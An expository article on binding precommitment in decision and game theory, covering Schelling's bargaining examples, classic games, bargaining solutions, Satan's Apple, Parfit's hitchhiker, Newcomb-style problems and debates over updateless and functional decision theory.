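# Binding Precommitment, Fairness and Acausal Bargaining

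## What a binding commitment is and when it could matter

A binding commitment is a restriction that an agent places on its own later choices and cannot undo. People make such commitments when they sign contracts that a court will enforce, or when they send someone to negotiate with instructions that nobody can change in time. A precommitment is a commitment that an agent makes before the interaction it wants to influence. Decision theory (the study of how one agent should choose) and game theory (the study of choices whose results depend on what other agents choose) deal with the subject, as does ethics when the question is how to share something fairly. The main question is when agents gain from being able to bind themselves, and when all of them would do better if nobody could.

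An agent can gain by giving up an option if other people respond to what it can and cannot do. Otherwise it could do just as well by keeping the option and not using it. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself." His example is the sale of a house. A buyer thinks the house is worth $20,000 and would like to pay $16,000. Telling the seller this achieves little, because the seller knows that the buyer would pay $19,000 rather than lose the house. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, and shows the seller the document. Buying the house for $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, which is more than it is worth to him, so the seller can either take $16,000 or lose the sale.

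The size of the forfeit matters. With $3,000 at stake, the buyer would still come out ahead at any price below $17,000, so the seller could hold out for nearly that much. The bet can also fail, as Schelling noticed, because the seller can find the third person and pay him a little to cancel it.

### Commitments, threats, promises and plans

A buyer who merely resolves to stop at $16,000 can freely drop that plan when the seller refuses, and the seller knows it. The bet turns the plan into a commitment because it changes what the buyer will want to do later. Collins notes in *Strategic moves and commitment* that a commitment must be observable as well as irreversible to influence anyone else. In the standard illustration, two drivers speed toward each other and one pulls off his steering wheel, which helps him only if the other driver sees it. In practice, irreversibility is often a matter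 of degree. Schelling thought it remarkable that people and nations have no simple, universal way of committing themselves, only a collection of doubtful ones.

The bet is an unconditional commitment because the buyer pays $16,000 or nothing, whatever the seller does. The content of a conditional commitment, such as a threat or promise, depends on the other side's commitments or on the outcome. Slantchev (2014), in *Credible Commitments*, defines a threat as a pledge to impose costs on an opponent who acts against one's wishes, and a promise as a pledge to provide benefits to an opponent who complies with them. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict* (first published in 1960), adds that a threat in the strict sense concerns something the threatener would rather not do when the time comes. By this definition, a homeowner makes a threat if he says he will shoot a trespasser, but gives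 a warning if he says he will call the police, since he would want to call them anyway.

Promises are harder to define. Schelling suggests that a promise is a commitment that the other party can enforce or release as it likes. The house buyer's bet, by contrast, works only because the seller cannot release him from it. The two kinds of commitment often occur together. For example, threatening spies with a relentless hunt will not bring them forward unless the government also promises immunity to those who give themselves up.

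Threats and promises can both lack credibility, meaning that the other side has no good reason to expect the agent to carry them out. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, traces this problem to timing. A threat is useful to the agent only beforehand, while it can still affect what the other side does. Afterward, the agent often has nothing to gain from carrying it out, and an intelligent opponent can foresee this. A binding commitment solves the problem by removing the later choice. One way to make a commitment binding is external enforcement, in which a court, ruler, machine or other outside power penalizes or prevents breaking an agreement. Myerson objects that appealing to the state only moves the problem, because something must also hold judges and officials to their roles. The alternative is a self-enforcing agreement, which each party has reason to keep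 if the others do, without any outside power.

### Four games

Game theorists write small games as tables. One party chooses a row, the other chooses a column, and each cell lists the row party's payoff, then the column party's. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one per party, in which no party could do better by changing only its own strategy. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off.

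In the Prisoner's Dilemma the two notions pull apart. Myerson gives it these payoffs:

| | Friendly | Aggressive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Friendly | 30, 30 | 0, 50 |
| Aggressive | 50, 0 | 20, 20 |

Aggression gives each party a higher payoff whatever the other does (50 rather than 30 if the other is friendly, 20 rather than 0 if the other is aggressive), so mutual aggression is the only Nash equilibrium. Mutual friendliness would be a Pareto improvement, worth 10 more to each. Talk alone does not get them there, even if they play twice. If one party promised to be friendly in the second round in return for friendliness in the first, and the other believed it, the promise would work, because a friendly partner in the second round is worth an extra 30 and aggression in the first gains only 20. But by the second round the promiser has nothing to gain by keeping his word, and both parties know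 this from the beginning.

Chicken differs in that the worst outcome comes when both parties are aggressive. In the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), the example is a pair of countries that dispute a patch of territory. A country that mobilizes alone takes the land, and if both mobilize they probably go to war. With illustrative numbers:

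| | Mobilize | Refrain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mobilize | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Refrain | 1, 3 | 2, 2 |

In two equilibria, exactly one country mobilizes, and each country prefers a different one. In a third, each country independently mobilizes with probability one half, so they collide a quarter of the time. Raising the loser's payoff from 1 to 1.5 lowers that probability to 0.4 and the chance of a collision to 16 percent.

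The ultimatum game has an order of moves. A proposer offers a responder part of a sum, say $10, and the responder either accepts or refuses, in which case both get nothing. With only two possible offers it looks like this, the proposer's payoff first:

| | Responder accepts | Responder refuses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proposer offers $5 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| Proposer offers $1 | 9, 1 | 0, 0 |

A responder who cares only about money will accept the dollar once it is offered. But there is also a Nash equilibrium in which the responder's strategy is to refuse anything below $5, so the proposer offers $5. The responder never has to carry out this refusal, and would not want to if a low offer came. The economist Reinhard Selten ruled out such equilibria with a stricter concept, subgame perfect equilibrium, which requires the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium from every point in the game onward.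 If the responder could make a binding commitment to refuse low offers, and the proposer knew of it before choosing, the even split would also be subgame perfect.

In the demand game, both parties name a share of the $10 at the same time. If the shares total $10 or less, each party gets the share it named; otherwise both get nothing.

| | Demand 3 | Demand 5 | Demand 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
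| Demand 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 5 | 3, 7 |
| Demand 5 | 5, 3 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| Demand 7 | 7, 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Every pair of demands that adds up to exactly $10 is a Nash equilibrium, from nearly everything for one party to nearly everything for the other. If the parties may ask for any amount, there is also an equilibrium in which both demand all of it and get nothing, since neither can do better by asking for less. Nash equilibrium therefore doesn't determine how the money is divided. Schelling saw the same problem in ordinary haggling. At any price that suits both sides, at least one of them would have conceded more, and the other knows it.

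### Ways of choosing a division

Bargaining theorists have proposed several rules for choosing one of the many possible divisions. All of them start from the set of outcomes the parties could agree on, and most also use the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they reach no agreement. The parties' utilities, u₁ and u₂, are numbers that represent how strongly each prefers one outcome to another, and d₁ and d₂ are their utilities at the disagreement point.

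- The Nash solution maximizes the product of the gains, (u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂).
- The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives both parties the same fraction of their best possible gain, and makes that fraction as large as it can be: (u₁ − d₁)/(m₁ − d₁) = (u₂ − d₂)/(m₂ − d₂), where m₁ and m₂ are the most each could get without pushing the other below the disagreement point.
- The egalitarian solution makes the gains equal, u₁ − d₁ = u₂ − d₂, and as large as possible.
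- The utilitarian solution maximizes the sum, u₁ + u₂.

Suppose Ann and Ben can share $100 if they agree on a split and otherwise get nothing. Ann's utility is the number of dollars she receives. Ben's is the square root of his dollars, so each further dollar matters less to him than the one before. The last column shows the effect of multiplying all of Ben's utilities by ten.

| Solution | Ann gets | Ben gets | Ann gets, Ben's utilities × 10 |
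| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nash | $66.67 | $33.33 | $66.67 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | $61.80 | $38.20 | $61.80 |
| Egalitarian | $9.51 | $90.49 | $61.80 |
| Utilitarian | $99.75 | $0.25 | $75.00 |

Multiplying Ben's utilities by ten changes nothing about Ben, just as measuring his height in different units wouldn't. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky divisions stay the same, but the egalitarian and utilitarian divisions change a lot because they compare Ann's utility directly with Ben's. Anyone who favors either of those two therefore has to explain where the common scale comes from.

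Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, derived the product rule from four conditions. No other available agreement should be better for both parties. Parties in symmetrical positions should get the same. The units of utility should make no difference. Finally, removing options the parties didn't choose should not change their agreement. The proof rescales the utilities so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the agreement with the largest product is (1, 1). No available agreement can then have utilities that add up to more than 2, because some lottery between it and (1, 1) would have a product above 1. The whole set of agreements therefore fits inside a symmetrical square with (1, 1) on its edge. If everything in the square were available, efficiency and symmetry would leave only (1, 1), and by the last condition the answer stays the same when the extra options are removed.

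That last condition is the disputed one. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replace it with the requirement, roughly, that a party should not end up worse off when the available agreements get better for it. Their four axioms yield a unique solution that differs from Nash's.

One way commitments can affect bargaining is by changing the disagreement point. If Ann could get $20 on her own, the Nash solution would give her $73.33 instead of $66.67, even though she never uses that option. An agent that can commit to a costly act if talks fail can also move the disagreement point. Schelling distinguishes this kind of threat from the kind he analyzes, in which the threatener insists on one particular outcome.

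### Before and after, and the cases to separate

A judgment of fairness or welfare can depend on whether one makes it ex ante, before the agents learn their position or the outcome of chance, or ex post, afterward. In *Rational Bargaining*, Peitler (2024) considers an arbitrator who must give one indivisible item to one of two people. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both recommend a coin flip, which treats the two equally ex ante but leaves one of them with nothing ex post. Peitler objects that an arbitrator who follows standard expected utility theory values the flip at the average of the two outcomes, so cannot strictly prefer it to both outcomes. This objection assumes that people do not care about the procedure itself, and Peitler accepts that a public coin flip might be better if they do. Peitler instead proposes scaling each party's utility from 0 at disagreement to 1 at that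 party's best outcome, then maximizing the sum.

Parties are behind a veil of ignorance, real or imagined, when they agree on terms without knowing which position they will hold, so they have to judge the terms ex ante. The philosopher John Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi disagreed about what people behind the veil would choose.

In acausal bargaining, agents that cannot affect or hear from each other reach mutually conditional terms by reasoning about how the others reason. Each predicts what the others would do for an agent that decides the way it does, then acts on that prediction. These agents may fall into a commitment race, in which each gains by committing before it learns what the others have committed to.

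Whether the ability to bind oneself is worth having depends first on who has it. In the simplest case, a single agent's only opponent is its own later self. Schelling mentions a smoker who vacations deep in the wilds without cigarettes. An extra option can do harm even when nobody else is watching, because the later self may use it. Fontaine (2024), in *Commitment, Cold War, and the battles of the self*, describes how Schelling in the 1970s applied tactics he had developed for conflicts between nations to a person divided into two selves.

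Sometimes only one of two parties can commit, like the house buyer with his bet. If both can commit unconditionally, the buyer may commit to paying no more than $16,000 while the seller commits to accepting no less than $19,000. Both may also be able to make commitments that respond to each other, as computer programs can if each reads the other's code before it acts. The timing of commitments can vary too. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (Geffner, 2026) models an informed adviser and a decision-maker, such as a shopkeeper who can guarantee a refund and a customer who can promise a tip. It analyzes five arrangements (either party alone, both at once, and both in sequence with either one going first), and the results for their joint welfare depend on the arrangement.

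Each of these cases should also be judged both ex ante and ex post. The house buyer's bet may have been a sensible gamble when he made it, but if the seller turns out to have another offer at $18,000, the buyer loses a house he would gladly have paid $19,000 for.

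## One agent binding its own later choices

Schelling's smoker leaves his cigarettes behind because he expects that he will later want them more than he wants to quit. Ulysses, sailing toward the Sirens, has the same kind of problem. An agent can also gain from binding itself even when its values never change and it reasons correctly throughout. In the simplest cases, only one agent can commit. Some of these cases also include a predictor of the agent's choices, which follows a fixed rule and does not bargain.

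### Satan's Apple

*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne 2003) describes a case called Satan's Apple, and *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) assigns numerical values to it. Satan cuts an apple in half, then cuts one of the halves in half, and so on forever. He offers Eve the first piece, the second 30 seconds later, the third 15 seconds after that, and so on, so he offers her every piece within a minute. Each piece is worth its size to Eve, so the first is worth 1/2, the second 1/4 and the third 1/8. If she takes infinitely many pieces, God expels her from Eden and she loses 10. There is no penalty for taking finitely many.

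Suppose Eve is sure that taking or refusing one piece won't affect what she does about the others. When Satan offers the first piece, she can reason that if she is going to take infinitely many of the later pieces, she will lose Eden whatever she does now, so she might as well have the extra 1/2. If she isn't, she gains 1/2 and loses nothing by taking the first piece. Either way she should take it. The same argument applies to every later piece, so she takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. Eve can foresee before the first offer that she will do worse than if she refused everything, which would give her 0, or took the first hundred pieces and stopped, which would give her almost 1.

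If Eve could decide about all the pieces at once, she would have no difficulty. Arntzenius and colleagues compare her with someone choosing an outfit from a finite wardrobe. If the green pants improve every outfit, the best outfit must include them, because swapping them in would improve any outfit that didn't. But Eve has no best set of pieces, since adding one more piece improves any finite set. So even though each piece is worth adding, it doesn't follow that she should take them all. She should just pick some large finite number.

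If Eve decides piece by piece, the power to bind herself puts her in the same position. She can commit at the start to taking the first million pieces and no more. (No stopping point is best, so Meacham allows an agent in this situation to choose anything within a tiny margin of the upper limit, which here is 1.) If she can't bind herself, she can still plan to stop after a million pieces, but when the next piece comes she can reconsider, and taking it still looks slightly better than refusing.

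The commitment has to be extremely reliable. Arntzenius and colleagues credit the philosopher Jamie Dreier with pointing out that even a small, independent chance of lapsing at each offer would defeat it. If Eve still had a one-in-ten-million chance of taking each later piece, then over infinitely many offers she would take infinitely many pieces with probability 1.

This problem arises only because there are infinitely many pieces. If God expelled Eve for taking a hundredth piece, she would stop at 99. Still, the case is awkward for standard decision theory because Eve seems to make no mistake. Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014), in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, add that agents like her are vulnerable to a money pump, a series of trades that each look good but together leave them poorer, even though their preferences have no obvious defect.

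### Parfit's hitchhiker and the blackmailer

Binding can also help in cases with only one or two choices, if somebody predicts them. The best-known example is Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) discusses a version in which a traveler is dying in the desert. A driver offers him a ride to the city if he will withdraw $1,000 on arrival and give it to her. She can't enforce the deal, but she detects lies with 99 percent accuracy. For the traveler, being left to die would be as bad as losing $1,000,000.

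Once the traveler is in the city, paying the driver costs $1,000 and gets him nothing, so he should not pay under either of the two standard versions of decision theory. Causal decision theory ranks acts by the good they can be expected to cause, and paying at that point causes nothing good. Evidential decision theory ranks acts by how good it would be to learn that one had done them, and from the fact that he had paid he would learn only that he was $1,000 poorer. If he follows either theory and knows it, he can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave him behind.

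To calculate how much a binding promise would be worth, we can count a free ride as 0 and assume the driver misjudges honest and dishonest travelers equally often.

| | Driver judges correctly (99%) | Driver errs (1%) | Expected result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traveler who would pay | −$1,000 | −$1,000,000 | −$10,990 |
| Traveler who would not pay | −$1,000,000 | $0 | −$990,000 |

For a traveler who would otherwise keep the money, the ability to bind himself in advance has an expected value of $979,010. Because the stakes are so uneven, it would still have some value if the driver were right only slightly more than half the time.

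Blackmail gives the victim the opposite incentive, to commit in advance to not paying. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026), a post on the online forum LessWrong, describes a near-perfect predictor who knows something embarrassing about the victim and can threaten to publish it unless he gets $100. The threat costs the predictor a little to make, and he makes it only if he expects the victim to pay. Once threatened, a victim who minds the embarrassment more than losing $100 does best to pay. But if he had bound himself beforehand to refuse, the predictor would not have made the threat.

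This commitment depends more on the predictor's accuracy than the hitchhiker's commitment does. Suppose the embarrassment is as bad as losing $500. A victim who has committed to refuse loses nothing if the predictor predicts him correctly, but loses $500 if it threatens him by mistake. A victim who would give in loses $100 if the predictor is right and nothing if it is wrong. If both errors are equally likely, committing to refuse is better only if the predictor errs less than one time in six. The victim also has to commit before the threat arrives, because a later commitment can't prevent it.

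### Extra options or extra willpower

Meacham distinguishes two senses in which an agent might be able to bind herself. In the first, she has extra options. An agent's choices can be represented as a branching tree in which earlier decisions lead to later ones. At each branching point she faces a decision problem, which consists of her current degrees of belief, her utilities and the acts available to her. A comprehensive strategy specifies one act for every decision problem she could face. An agent with extra options can select any such strategy at any branching point and go directly to the outcome that following it would have produced. Meacham also allows for partial commitments, which settle some later choices and leave the others open.

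It might instead mean having extra willpower. The agent still faces all her later choices, but she always does what she planned.

Only extra options help a standard expected-utility maximizer, who at each moment performs the act with the highest expected utility. Suppose Eve has an iron will and follows standard decision theory. If she plans to take every piece, she does so and loses Eden. If she plans to stop after a million, she would have to refuse the next piece, which standard theory requires her to take, and so would cease to be a standard maximizer. Extra options avoid that conflict by letting her make a single choice at the start to take a million pieces and stop. This choice itself has a higher expected utility than going on one piece at a time.

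Meacham acknowledges that the line between the two is open to dispute. One could say that a person with an iron will chooses the final outcome when she adopts the plan, and so does have extra options.

### Whether an agent who cannot bind itself is at fault

Arntzenius and colleagues accept that an Eve who can't bind herself or otherwise influence her later choices is rationally required to take every piece. They deny that this shows anything wrong with her or with decision theory. They write that rational agents can suffer "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind."

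They reject the idea that Eve's sequence of choices is irrational even though each choice in it is rational. They argue that a rule about whole sequences would give Eve no reason to act, because she only ever decides about one piece at a time. To make their conclusion easier to accept, they imagine infinitely many advisors who decide for Eve and all want what is best for her. Each sits in a separate cubicle and decides about one piece. Advisor 37 knows that nothing he does will affect the others, so he should say yes to piece 37. The other advisors are in the same position, so they all say yes, and Eve loses Eden although none of them advised her badly.

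Meacham draws a general claim from this defense and calls it the Binding Principle. It holds that a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a decision theory if the result arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. Arntzenius and colleagues didn't state the principle in their paper, but they confirmed to Meacham that it was what they had in mind.

The principle has an awkward consequence for its proponents, who describe themselves as causal decision theorists. In Newcomb's problem, a very reliable predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box if she expects the agent to take only that box, and leaves it empty if she expects the agent to also take a second box, which contains $1,000. Causal decision theorists take both boxes, because the predictor has already made her prediction, and usually leave with $1,000. Evidential decision theorists take only the closed box and usually leave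 with $1,000,000. Defenders of the causal theory can answer that evidential decision theorists do worse in other cases, such as one that Arntzenius devised and Meacham discusses. The Yankees have a 90 percent chance of winning each of ten games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the bettor whether she will win it. An evidential decision theorist then always bets on the Red Sox, because a winning bet on them pays more and a losing one costs less, and she should expect to lose $7 over the series. A causal decision theorist ignores the predictor, bets on the Yankees and should expect to win $7.

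But an evidential decision theorist who could bind herself would commit to betting on the Yankees before hearing any predictions, so by the Binding Principle her losses don't count against her theory. A causal decision theorist who could bind herself would still end up with $1,000 in Newcomb's problem if the predictor had made the prediction before she was born. So the principle answers the causal theorists' reply but not the original complaint against them.

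This shows only that the principle is inconvenient for them. Meacham's argument that it is false rests on an analogy with mixed acts, in which an agent lets a coin or other chance device decide. A man must go to Damascus or Aleppo, and Death, an excellent predictor, is waiting in whichever city he predicted the man would choose. Causal decision theory gives the man no stable answer, because leaning toward either city gives him reason to think that Death is there and that the other would be safer. Some of the theory's defenders point out that the difficulty disappears if he can toss a coin that Death can't predict, which would give him a 50 percent chance of survival. Meacham answers that a man with such a coin faces a different and much easier problem. Omniscience would be useful too, but nobody thinks a decision theory may give bad advice to everyone who isn't omniscient. He says the same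 about Eve, who would be fine if she could bind herself but would then be in a different situation.

Meacham does accept the weaker claim that if no decision rule could avoid some bad result without binding, the result would not be a fault in any particular rule. This doesn't rescue standard theory in Eve's case, because an agent who follows a different rule can stop taking pieces without having bound herself to do so. Likewise, if all the advisors followed the rule "yes to the first million pieces, no to the rest", Eve would stay in Eden, although none of them could influence any other. The rule tells the advisor for piece 1,000,001 to say no, but he can object that his refusal would never make the difference. The main disagreement between the two sides is whether that objection settles the matter.

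### Acting as though one had been bound

The rule that Meacham offers as an example tells agents, in effect, to do what they would have wanted to bind themselves to do. It ranks comprehensive strategies by their cohesive expected utility:

CoEU(CS) = Σᵢ ic(wᵢ : CS) · iu(wᵢ)

- CS is the proposition that the agent acts in accordance with a particular comprehensive strategy.
- Each wᵢ is one way the world might be, described in full. The sum runs over all of them.
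- iu(wᵢ) is the utility of that world according to the agent's initial utilities.
- ic(wᵢ : CS) is the initial credence (degree of belief) that the world is like that, on the supposition that the agent follows the strategy. The colon is a placeholder. An evidential decision theorist fills it with ordinary conditional probability, and a causal decision theorist with a probability that tracks what following the strategy would bring about.

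The agent finds a strategy with the highest total and performs the act it prescribes for the problem in front of her. For Eve, "take the first n pieces and refuse the rest" scores 1 − 1/2ⁿ, while "take everything" scores −9. Again, no strategy scores highest, but many come close to 1, so she may stop at some large number. For the hitchhiker, "pay on arrival" scores −$10,990 and "don't pay" scores −$990,000, so he pays. Neither of them needs a contract, a plan or unusual willpower. Meacham also gives a version that uses the agent's present utilities and her present expectation of what her initial credences were. He does this to show that such a rule, like standard theory, can depend only on her current credences, current utilities and available acts.

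A closely related idea developed on LessWrong, where Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, asked what output an AI's decision algorithm should return when it receives a given set of memories and sensory data. Later writers called his answer updateless decision theory. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states a revised version precisely. Let f be a complete policy, which assigns an output to every possible input. The algorithm computes

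EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E)

where the sum runs over possible histories E of the world, M(f, E) is how probable the algorithm takes history E to be if it implements f, and U(E) is the utility of that history. It finds the policy f\* with the highest value, and on receiving input X it returns f\*(X). The input determines which part of the policy applies, but the algorithm never uses it to discard histories and recalculate. An updateless agent therefore follows the policy that looked best from its prior, even after learning facts that make the prescribed act costly.

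This is almost the same calculation as Meacham's, with policies in place of comprehensive strategies. The main addition is that Dai treats the agent as an algorithm, whose output can make a difference in several places at once, for example inside a predictor who is working out what the algorithm would do. (If the predictor is itself updateless, each side's best policy depends on the other's, which creates problems that a lone agent doesn't have.)

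The standard test case is the one that Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, introduced. Omega, a trustworthy predictor, tells the agent that it has just tossed a fair coin. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, provided it predicted that the agent would hand over $100 on tails. The coin landed tails, and Omega asks for the $100. Before the toss, the two policies were worth:

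- Pay on tails: ½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950
- Refuse on tails: ½ × $0 + ½ × $0 = $0

If the agent had known about the game in advance, it could have arranged to forfeit $1,000 to a third party for refusing, much like Schelling's house buyer. Nesov excludes this by having the agent learn of the game only after the toss. LessWrong's wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that causal and evidential decision theorists then refuse to pay, although both would have agreed to the deal beforehand. An updateless agent pays, and Omega doesn't need to be infallible for this to be the better policy. If the agent's utility is proportional to money, paying is worthwhile as long as it makes Omega more than one percentage point likelier to predict payment.

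The figure of $4,950 depends on which games the agent thought it might face. A commenter on Nesov's post imagined a counterpart, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to those who would have refused to pay Omega. Most people have no reason to expect either one, but suppose an agent will meet one of them and thinks No-mega has probability p. A policy of paying Omega is then worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × p, so paying is better only if p is below about 33 percent.

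In a symmetrical version of the offer, Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, then gives the agent $10,000 if the agent would also have paid had it landed the other way. An agent who always pays gains $9,900, and one who always refuses gets nothing. This is a stronger argument for the updateless policy than the original mugging, because the agent who pays is sure to end up richer in fact as well as in expectation.

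An older proposal, Edward McClennen's resolute choice, gives plans a more direct role. McClennen argued in 1990 that it can be rational to carry out a plan one has adopted even when the next step, considered on its own, no longer looks best. If a resolute Eve has decided to stop after a million pieces, she stops because she decided to. Meacham groups resolute choice with the theories of Michael Bratman and of David Gauthier, who applied a similar idea to keeping agreements. In Satan's Apple, all three theories can require Eve to stop once she has planned to, whereas cohesive decision theory only permits it. But they depend on an earlier plan or commitment, which cohesive and updateless agents don't need. Someone who has never heard of Omega, for example, has no plan about it to carry out.

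### Why follow the earlier judgment?

Yudkowsky and Soares defend a theory in the same family, functional decision theory, in which an agent treats its choice as the output of a mathematical function that predictors may also be evaluating, and picks the output with the best results. They argue that if it is rational to precommit to an act, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though one had. Actual precommitments take foresight and often money, and an agent who acts as it would have committed to act needs neither. They also object that evidential decision theorists will sometimes pay to avoid learning something. The bettor on the Red Sox, for example, would pay to keep the predictor quiet if she could. Their main argument is that agents who follow functional decision theory get better results, as in the case of the driver, where agents who pay tend to survive.

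Their critics answer that rewards of this kind don't show which act is rational. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a variant of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent and the agent sees $1,000,000 in one and $1,000 in the other. The predictor put in the $1,000,000 only if she expected the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, holds that taking both is rational because it guarantees an extra $1,000, even though people who irrationally take one box usually end up richer. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this is the hitchhiker's problem presented differently, and that people who would pay the driver but take both boxes are responding to the framing. They may be right, but framing also affects how people judge the hitchhiker's problem. Some of the appeal of paying the driver surely comes from the thought that one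 shouldn't cheat somebody who saved one's life, which has nothing to do with policies or predictions.

A more basic objection is to ask why anyone should do what seemed reasonable by her initial credences when she now has better ones. Meacham thinks it is hard to turn this into an argument. If "reasonable" means maximizing expected utility by one's current credences, the objection assumes that standard theory is correct. If the question is why one should believe the cohesive theory, he answers that we should believe it to the extent that it gives the right results in particular cases. He also points out that cohesive agents do learn, because a strategy can prescribe different acts for different states of belief. MacAskill (2019) misses this in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. He imagines someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches but has since discovered that she prefers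 hummus, and he assumes that judging by her prior would make her choose avocado. Abram Demski, a defender of updateless decision theory, replies in a comment that the best policy even by her prior is to eat whichever she turns out to like.

It is less clear what the initial credences are. Meacham finds it arbitrary to use the first beliefs a person ever had, and prefers the credences she ought to have if she had no evidence. Philosophers disagree about whether only one such set is reasonable. If several are, two people with the same evidence and the same goals could be required to act differently when they meet Omega.

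Meacham also mentions a case in which acting as though bound can be worse than being bound. An alcoholic likes the atmosphere at the local bar but believes that she will drink if she goes. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so cohesive decision theory recommends going, even though she will probably drink once she is there. Unless she can bind herself not to drink, she had better stay at home. The theory evaluates each strategy on the assumption that she will follow it, so its advice is dangerous for agents who may not.

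If we judge the theory by cases, as Meacham suggests, it matters whether the agent actually receives the benefit. When Eve stops after a million pieces, she is better off in her actual life. The hitchhiker who pays has usually received the benefit already. In the counterfactual mugging, the agent who pays on tails never receives it, and the only reason to pay is the calculation made before the toss.

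MacAskill takes this to an extreme in a case called Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a live bomb that will burn her to death if she takes it, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb in the left box only if she predicted that the agent would take the right one. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion times, and she left a note saying that she predicted "right". The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face a prediction again.

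An agent with a policy of taking the left box loses nothing unless the predictor errs, while taking the right box costs her $100 almost every time. Judged in advance, taking the left box is therefore the better policy unless she would pay more than a hundred trillion trillion dollars to avoid burning to death. So under functional decision theory, she takes the left box and burns. MacAskill objects that this violates a minimal requirement he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, that someone who is certain of each act's payoff should choose the act with the highest payoff for her.

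Demski replies, in comments on the essay, that the agent is like a gambler who took a bet at trillion-trillion-to-one odds, lost, and now complains that the bet was irrational. He argues that because the case specifies the predictor's error rate, we should judge policies by the chances that rate gives them. The comparison describes the policy fairly but doesn't quite answer the objection, because the agent in front of the boxes, unlike a gambler who has lost, can still take back the stake and needs a reason not to.

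Another commenter suggests that the dispute is partly about values. The predictor may have simulated the agent looking at a bomb, so she can't tell whether she is real or simulated. If she cares only about herself, she can reason that her choice doesn't matter if she is simulated, and that she should take the right-hand box if she is real. Updateless decision theory can't represent this attitude, because it assigns utilities to whole histories of the world, and nothing in such a history marks one person as "me". A further comment points out that even this selfish agent would have wanted to bind herself to the left box before she opened her eyes. But she didn't bind herself, and the first commenter sees no obvious reason why saving herself now would be irrational.

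MacAskill prefers to evaluate dispositions and acts separately. Being disposed to pay drivers can be best even if paying is the wrong act once the hitchhiker reaches the city. Arntzenius and colleagues similarly think that rational agents should welcome the ability to bind themselves, but that agents who lack this ability do nothing wrong by acting differently than they would have bound themselves to act. This view leaves the hitchhiker with no reason to pay when he has to decide.

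### Calling it commitment theory

Academic philosophers have mostly stayed with standard decision theory. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), thinks only a handful of academic decision theorists accept functional decision theory. The 2026 post on "commitment theory" tries to avoid the disagreement by dropping the claim that paying Omega or taking the left box is rational. It proposes that people make one general commitment now to always do whatever it would have been good to have precommitted to. Someone who has made this commitment pays the driver, refuses the blackmailer and takes the left box. She can agree that these acts are irrational in the usual sense and still do them out of something like loyalty to her past self.

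The general commitment also covers unforeseen games, which answers Nesov's point that nobody can prepare for a game they haven't heard of. But it relies on extra willpower, since the later options all remain open, so it works only for people prepared to depart from standard theory when the time comes. The author accepts this, and regards it as an empirical question whether anyone could keep such a commitment when facing a bomb. The problem about initial credences applies here too, because whether it would have been good to precommit to paying Omega depends on how likely one thought it was to meet Omega rather than No-mega. The post leaves such details for later research.

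In a comment on the post, Dai objects that it concedes too much. The meaning of "rational" is part of the question of how one ought to act, and he thinks winning that argument is more important than making the theory's recommendations easier to accept. Until we have ruled out the simpler account that we should always do what is rational, he doesn't want to say that we should force our future selves to be irrational. The author, who privately thinks the original theories are closer to the truth, replies that rationality might have two parts, one for choices and one for commitments. Dai is willing to consider this, but worries that if the new vocabulary catches on mainly because it is more palatable, people will later find it harder to agree on what rationality is.

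## Bargaining when one side or both can commit

The driver in the desert and the blackmailer follow fixed rules, so only the traveler or the victim has a decision to make. In bargaining, both sides decide, and both may try to commit themselves. Schelling imagined a culture in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. Suppose the buyer and seller of a house each know the worst price the other would accept. If the buyer says "$16,000, cross my heart" before the seller has committed to anything, the seller can only accept or lose the sale, so he accepts, and the first firm offer sets the price. If only some people keep such oaths, and everyone knows who they are, then only those people can make firm offers.

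### When only one side can commit

Without such an oath, negotiators need other ways of making a demand firm. Many of Schelling's examples take authority away from the negotiators. Union officials who want a wage of $2, and expect management to offer $1.60, may tell their members that the company can afford $2 and that only incompetent negotiators would settle for much less. If the members believe this, the officials could lose their jobs by accepting $1.60, and management knows it. A government can do something similar by stirring up public opinion against any concession, or by negotiating under a law when the legislature won't meet in time to change it.

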